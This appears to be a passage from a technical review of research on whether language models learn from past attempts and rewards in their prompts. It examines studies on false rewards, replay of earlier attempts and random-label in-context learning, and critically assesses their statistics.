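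The most direct test of whether an agent has learned a general learning rule is whether it improves with practice on a new kind of goal or rule. Pappalardo tested the XLand-MiniGrid agent on standard MiniGrid tasks with different layouts. After 20 episodes, it scored 0.75 at unlocking a door, compared with 0.03 for random moves, but only 0.11 on the largest room with a locked door and a key. These scores do not show how well it did in its first episode, so some of the success may be skill carried over from training.

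*Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) describes a larger change of task. A language model trains on games such as Minesweeper and Blackjack, then has to learn others, including Mastermind and a maze. The two sets differ in their rules, observations and best strategies. However, the model's earlier training text probably included descriptions of Mastermind, so a game absent from its reinforcement learning may still be familiar.

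## Language models given their own past attempts and rewards

Most of the agents described so far were trained specifically to use their history. Large language models learn mainly from ordinary text, yet several groups report that they improve by trial and error when the prompt contains their earlier attempts and a score for each. If so, in-context reinforcement learning can arise without special training. *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?* (Kwon, Koh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the scores cause the improvement and found that false scores worked almost as well as true ones.

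### Learning from right and wrong guesses

*LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners* (Monea, Bosselut and colleagues, 2024) reported an early positive result in text classification. Models were given thousands of short queries, such as questions from bank customers, and had to name the intent behind each, such as "declined transfer". The prompt did not list the 77 possible intents. After each guess, a program added to the prompt the query, the guess and whether the guess was right. It did not reveal the correct answer when the guess was wrong.

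The accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 17.2% to 10.4% when the prompt kept every earlier guess. It improved greatly when the program discarded the wrong guesses, reaching 66.0% when each prompt included a random tenth of the right ones. A prompt full of correctly labelled examples gave 84.6%.

A hand-written rule therefore did part of the learning, as in RA-DT. The filtered prompt contained only correct examples, and researchers already knew that language models can learn from those. Monea and colleagues acknowledge the similarity but point out that the model had to find the correct answers by guessing.

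They also tried prompts with a random tenth of all the guesses, right and wrong, and changed only the verdicts:

| Verdicts in the prompt | Accuracy, 77 banking intents | Accuracy, CLINC150 (150 intents) |
|---|---|---|
| No past guesses | 17.2% | 24.6% |
| True | 45.8% | 58.2% |
| None | 30.8% | 38.8% |
| Inverted | 28.2% | 44.8% |

Accuracy was 13 to 19 points higher with true verdicts than with missing or inverted ones, so the model used the verdicts. But accuracy also rose by 11 to 20 points without true verdicts, a gain that Monea and colleagues describe as negligible. Seeing queries next to plausible intents evidently helped whether or not the guesses were correct.

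That help disappeared when the researchers replaced the intent names with arbitrary ones, each made of the word "label" and a number. The model could no longer guess an answer from its meaning, so only the rewards could identify the right label. Llama's accuracy on CLINC150 then rose from 0.8% to 27.6% with the filter, but models did not improve at all without rewards. This shows that the whole procedure needs rewards, but not that the model itself uses them, because the filter also needs them.

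### Scores for each attempt

Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) made the stronger claim in *Reward Is Enough* that language models can maximise a numerical reward during ordinary use. Their prompt contains the task, all earlier attempts that fit, and a number labelled "Reward" for each attempt or step. In one version, the instructions alternate between giving a completely different answer and giving one that will score higher. In another, the model chooses between the two.

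One task was the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. GPT-4.1 proposed solutions and, with a different prompt, scored each step by whether 24 still seemed reachable. In one attempt with 4, 9, 10 and 13, the first step, 10 − 4 = 6, received the maximum score of 3, and the second, 13 − 6 = 7, received 0. A good use of these scores would be to keep the first step and change the second to 13 − 9 = 4, since 4 × 6 = 24.

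After 50 attempts, the alternating version had solved 90% of 100 problems, compared with 49% for independent attempts and 44% for Reflexion, a method in which the model writes a note about what went wrong and reads it before trying again. A problem counted as solved if any attempt succeeded, so varied answers could raise these figures even without learning. But variety alone was not enough, since the model did much worse when Song and colleagues asked only for different answers and left out the rewards. Setting all rewards to zero or keeping only the last three attempts also lowered performance.

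In ScienceWorld, a text game about simple science experiments, GPT-4.1 mini reached an average best score of 88 out of 100 with this method, compared with 74 with Reflexion and 75 with independent attempts.

Song and colleagues also wanted a task that the model could not solve from memory. They gave GPT-4.1 mini the titles of 30 papers published after its training data ended, asked it to write the abstracts, and scored each attempt by how much of the real abstract's wording it contained. The score reached 0.59 over 200 rounds, while the best of 1,024 independent attempts reached 0.44. This is good evidence that the record of past attempts and rewards helped, but the score does not penalise extra words, so the model could have raised it partly by writing more.

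In another test, Song and colleagues attached random rewards of 1 or 10 to the same responses and measured how much attention each response received in Qwen3-32B. In 597 of the model's 2,048 attention heads, attention varied with the reward, at a threshold that about 102 heads would pass by chance. Of these heads, 249 attended more to responses with high rewards and 348 to responses with low ones. The reward therefore affects the model's attention, but this test, like the decoded signals in the maze agents, doesn't show whether the reward changes the next attempt.

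### False rewards

Kwon and colleagues studied only prompts that contain raw attempts and rewards, without summaries or notes. They tested Qwen-3.5-9B on 40 tasks from each of three benchmarks (HumanEval+, MBPP+ and ScienceWorld), although their abstract mentions four. In HumanEval+ and MBPP+, the model writes a short program, and its reward is the share of tests the program passes. The model made 50 attempts at each programming task and 10 at each ScienceWorld task.

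The prompts showed true rewards, flipped rewards, random rewards or none. A flipped reward is

$$r_{\text{flipped}} = r_{\max} - r + r_{\min},$$

so a program that passed 90% of its tests appears to have passed 10%. With true rewards, the model clearly beat a baseline that saw no past attempts. With random or missing rewards it did about equally well. Flipped rewards lowered its scores slightly on the programming tasks, but it still did much better than the baseline. As explained earlier, insensitivity to flipped rewards is what one would expect from replay.

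The statistical tests do not rule out a moderate effect of rewards. Kwon and colleagues compared final scores under true rewards with those under random and missing rewards, and found no significant difference in any of the six comparisons. On HumanEval+, the score was 3.7 percentage points higher with true rewards than with none (95% confidence interval −5.6 to 13.0). They consider even the upper ends of the intervals small compared with the total improvement, but 13 points would be small only if the total improvement were very large. They did not report such a test for flipped rewards, the condition in which the curves differed most.

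Rewards had more effect when they were given as words than as numbers. When the researchers replaced the ScienceWorld scores with "failure", "partial failure", "partial success" and "success", flipping these labels clearly hurt performance. Monea and colleagues also gave their verdicts in words, which may partly explain why they found a larger effect of reward.

### The 360 comparisons

In these experiments, each attempt influenced the next, so prompts with different rewards also contained different attempts. To remove this difference, Kwon and colleagues collected five independent attempts at each task and showed the same five under every reward condition. They tested six models on 30 problems from each programming benchmark, for a total of 360 model-problem pairs.

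| Result | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No improvement over the baseline | 213 | 59.2% |
| Improved, but true rewards did not beat both random and flipped ones | 133 | 36.9% |
| Improved, and true rewards beat both | 14 | 3.9% |

Kwon and colleagues conclude that the content of the reward has little direct influence. The table is weaker evidence for this than it appears, because it counts ties as evidence against the reward's influence. If a model solves a problem perfectly under every reward condition, that model-problem pair goes into the middle row, even though no reward could have improved the score.

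True rewards came first of the three conditions in 14 of the 147 improved pairs. If rewards had no effect and no two conditions ever tied, true rewards would have come first in at least a third of those pairs, or 49. Unless true rewards did harm, ties must account for most of the shortfall, so the count of 14 cannot be used to estimate how often rewards matter. When attempts accumulated, as in the first experiment, the same classification put about half of the improvements on MBPP+ in the reward-sensitive group.

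Results also differed greatly between models. GPT-5-mini improved on 39 of its 60 problems, Qwen-3.5-9B on 19 and Llama 3.1 8B on 10. Most of the detailed analyses that follow used only Qwen-3.5-9B. Kwon and colleagues did not test any model they knew to have more than 100 billion parameters.

### How often the model repeats itself

If the model used rewards as a reinforcement learner does, it should repeat its good attempts and avoid its bad ones. Kwon and colleagues put ten attempts at a programming task into the prompt and tracked whether the model replayed the attempts with the lowest and highest rewards. They counted a new program as a replay if it had the same structure as an earlier one after they standardised details that do not affect how a program runs.

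They also measured replay directly from the model's probabilities. Suppose that the attempt they followed, $x$, is $n$ tokens long, and let $P(x\mid D)$ be the probability that the model writes it when the prompt contains the task, the instructions and the record $D$. The leave-one-out difference is

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\,\log\frac{P(x\mid \text{all ten attempts})}{P(x\mid \text{the other nine})}.$$

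This measure shows how much more likely the model is to write an attempt again because the attempt is in its context. Without rewards, the value was 0.416 for the worst attempt and 0.162 for the best. A value of 0.416 means that each token becomes about 1.5 times as likely on average.

Rewards shifted these values in the direction that reinforcement learning predicts. A true low reward reduced the value for the worst attempt to 0.360, and a false high reward raised it to 0.474. The largest shift relative to no reward was 0.058, or 14% of the 0.416 that came from exposure. Kwon and colleagues emphasise this figure, but it covers only half of the range between the true and false rewards. Replacing the true reward with the false one raised the value by 0.114, or 27% of the exposure effect.

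The replay rates are easier to interpret:

| Prompt | Worst attempt | Best attempt | Any of the ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| No past attempts | 0.7% | 1.1% | 16.3% |
| Attempts without rewards | 3.1% | 1.8% | 34.3% |
| Attempts with true rewards | 2.5% | 3.0% | 30.5% |
| Reward of the followed attempt flipped | 3.0% | 1.6% | 31–32% |
| All rewards set to zero | 2.3% | 1.7% | 27–28% |
| Instruction not to repeat failures | 2.4% | 2.3% | 30% |
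| Followed attempt moved to the end | 3.2% | 13.2% | 29% (worst), 42% (best) |

The model wrote one of the ten programs 16.3% of the time without seeing them, because it often solves a problem in the same way. Showing it the programs doubled this rate. Labelling every attempt a failure, or telling the model to try something different, barely reduced the doubled rate. This is strong evidence that seeing the programs makes the model repeat them, and that neither rewards nor instructions easily prevent this.

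The evidence that rewards hardly matter is less clear. For the best attempt, exposure without rewards raised replay by 0.7 percentage points, and adding true rewards raised it by another 1.2. Both increases are small. If Kwon and colleagues sampled a total of 500 programs for each condition, a rate of 3% would have a standard error of about 0.8 percentage points. The paper's appendix also gives different rates for the flipped reward, 3.6% for the worst attempt and 2.4% for the best.

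The effect of position is too large to be noise. Moving the best attempt to the end of the prompt raised its replay rate from 3.0% to 13.2% (14.9% in the appendix). Kwon and colleagues conclude that position matters more than reward. But the same move hardly raised the replay rate of the worst attempt, and when the researchers added five extra copies of an attempt, the rates were 22.8% for the best and 3.5% for the worst. A model that only copied recent or frequent text would not have favoured the best attempt. The model may have used the reward, or it may have responded to the quality of the code without it. Moving the attempts with no rewards attached would help to separate the two explanations.

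Reasoning may also make Qwen-3.5-9B more selective about which attempts it replays. When it wrote a short thought before its program, it replayed the best attempt 5.7% of the time and the worst 1.3%. Most of the other tests with this model asked for just code or a single action, with no explanation. This result is consistent with Monea and colleagues' earlier suggestion that models might learn from mistakes only when they reason about them explicitly.

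### Scrambled programs and shuffled actions

Copying alone would not explain improvement, because a copied attempt is no better than the original. Kwon and colleagues therefore asked what makes an attempt useful to the model. They filled the prompt with ten attempts from different sources and damaged some of them. In MBPP, they reordered the middle lines of a program, interleaved lines from two programs, or inserted a random token that stopped the program from running. In ScienceWorld, they reordered or mixed the recorded actions.

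| Attempts in the prompt | MBPP | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Independent attempts at the same task | 0.250 | −32.5 |
| The model's own accumulated history | 0.245 | −42.2 |
| That history, with the middle reordered | 0.243 | −38.6 |
| That history, with attempts interleaved | 0.251 | −39.7 |
| That history, with an inserted error | 0.242 | Not tested |
| Attempts at a different task | 0.122 | −43.0 |
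| Random valid code or actions | 0.102 | −68.2 |

(ScienceWorld scores can be negative because some mistakes bring a penalty of 100.)

Damaged attempts worked as well as intact ones, so the model does not seem to need a correct program or a sensible sequence of actions. Kwon and colleagues infer that it relies on the attempts' surface form and on whether they concern the right task. The model may also use their content, since a scrambled program still contains the relevant function name, variables and formulas, and a shuffled episode still lists useful actions. It could pick out the right pieces and assemble them itself.

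The experiment also lacks scores for an empty prompt, so it does not show whether the intact history helped the model. If it did not help, damaging it could not remove any benefit. This is plausible, because Qwen-3.5-9B had improved on only 8 of 30 MBPP+ problems in the earlier test with fixed attempts.

The MBPP results give good support to the claim that attempts must come from the right task, since using attempts from the wrong task halved the score. In ScienceWorld, the model scored −43.0 with attempts from another task and −42.2 with its own history, a difference well within the variation between samples. Kwon and colleagues attribute the smaller drop than in MBPP to the actions that ScienceWorld tasks share. The model scored about ten points higher with independent attempts at the right task than with either, so relevance may still matter in ScienceWorld, but practice had apparently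 not made the model's history more useful.

### The parallel with random labels

Kwon and colleagues argue that learning from rewards in this way is a special case of ordinary in-context learning, where a prompt contains worked examples. They base the comparison on a 2022 paper by Min, Lyu and colleagues. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* replaced the correct labels in such examples with random ones, so a glowing film review might be labelled "negative". Across 26 datasets and six language models with up to 175 billion parameters, each used in two ways, random labels reduced performance by only 0 to 5 percentage points.

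Other changes usually lowered performance more. Replacing the examples' text with unrelated sentences mostly lowered it by 3 to 16 points. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered it by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted the label directly. The model seems to have used the examples to infer that it should sort film reviews into positive and negative, which it could already do. This report calls that task inference. Random labels had the least effect on MetaICL, a model with extra training in learning from examples, lowering its performance by 0.1 to 0.9 points. Training a model to use its context therefore does not guarantee that it will use the part researchers intend.

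Later work limited this conclusion. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023) flipped every label in prompts with 16 examples per class, so a model that followed the examples should give wrong answers when scored against the original labels. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, while small models mostly kept their original answers. Large models could also learn labels with no meaning in the task, such as "foo" and "bar".

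Training to follow instructions made models less likely to use flipped labels. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) reports that further training with arbitrary symbols as labels restored their ability to do so. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) reports that models use the labels in the prompt, but that preferences from their original training persist and labels near the end of the prompt count for more. Position has a similar effect on replay.

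The task and the number of examples matter as well as model size. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) found that even models with just over a billion parameters could learn flipped labels in some tasks. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) found that a model needed many more examples to adopt flipped labels than to adopt a persona. Kwon and colleagues showed models at most ten attempts at a time in their programming tests, so false rewards might have had more influence with a longer record.

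*Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that small models never learn the flipped mapping. The models gave the flipped label about 52% of the time, which is close to guessing. Part of the paper's evidence is less informative: none of the models' answers matched both the true label and the flipped one, but no answer could, because the two labels are opposites.

These studies suggest that rewards may also have a weak effect because a language model can often judge a program by reading it, whereas in Dark Room only the reward reveals the goal. A model that recognizes a program as correct has reason to distrust a reward of 0. If it ignores that reward, it will look insensitive to rewards even if it could learn from them when it had no better information. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments cannot distinguish a model that fails to understand the reward from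 one that understands it but follows its own preference. Monea and colleagues came closer to a fair test by using arbitrary labels, which a model cannot work out from what it already knows.

### Notes, feedback and further training

Summarising past attempts avoids much of the copying. When Kwon and colleagues replaced the attempts with Reflexion's written notes, the model reproduced one of the ten programs only about 12% of the time, less often than with no record. In ScienceWorld, the notes worked about as well as attempts with true rewards. But a note must contain a useful diagnosis, which small models often fail to produce. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) tested Reflexion on Qwen3-4B without further training. After three attempts, the model had solved 9.8% of Minesweeper games, compared with 8.6% without Reflexion, and 12.1% of Sokoban puzzles, compared with 12.9%.

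The same paper then trained the model to write better notes. It credited each note with the reward from the next attempt, and each attempt with rewards from later attempts as well as its own, as in RL². Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning on single attempts, this raised success rates by 11 percentage points in Sokoban, 14 in Minesweeper and 19 in Webshop, a simulated shopping task. In *MAGE*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) used a similar method for games with several agents but rewarded only the final episode, so that earlier ones could serve as practice. Both methods train the model to use its history to earn more reward, which ordinary text prediction does not. Neither result shows that the trained model responds to the scores themselves, since the record also contains what happened in each attempt.

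*TR-ICRL* (Jiang, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) adds a model's comments on its past attempts to the prompt, without training the model. For each question, a program finds similar questions without known answers, and the model answers each of them eight times. The program treats the most common answer as correct, and the model comments on each attempt after seeing whether it matched. With these comments in the prompt, the model answers the original question several times, and the program again selects the most common answer. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy rose from 7.9% to 18.8% on AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition. Selecting the most common answer can raise accuracy by itself, so this gain does not isolate the effect of the rewards. Longer records sometimes lowered accuracy, and Qwen3-8B fell below its starting score on another competition after six and ten rounds.

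Klissarov, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback*, tested larger models with richer feedback. After each failed attempt, a teacher model with access to the solution explained what was wrong without giving away the answer. This makes the test easier than one with only a numerical reward, because the feedback can point to the mistake. GPT-5 and three Gemini 2.5 models solved more problems over several turns, but all of them still failed on many. GPT-5 generally gained more than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

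Klissarov and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train models on such conversations. Gemini 2.5 Flash nearly caught up with the much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro on a hard mathematics test. After training only on mathematics, it also made better use of feedback in programming and logic puzzles, and improved at poker and Wordle. Untrained models tended to replay their first answer, and training reduced this tendency. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 date from 2025 and stronger models have since replaced them, so these results may understate what current models can do with feedback.
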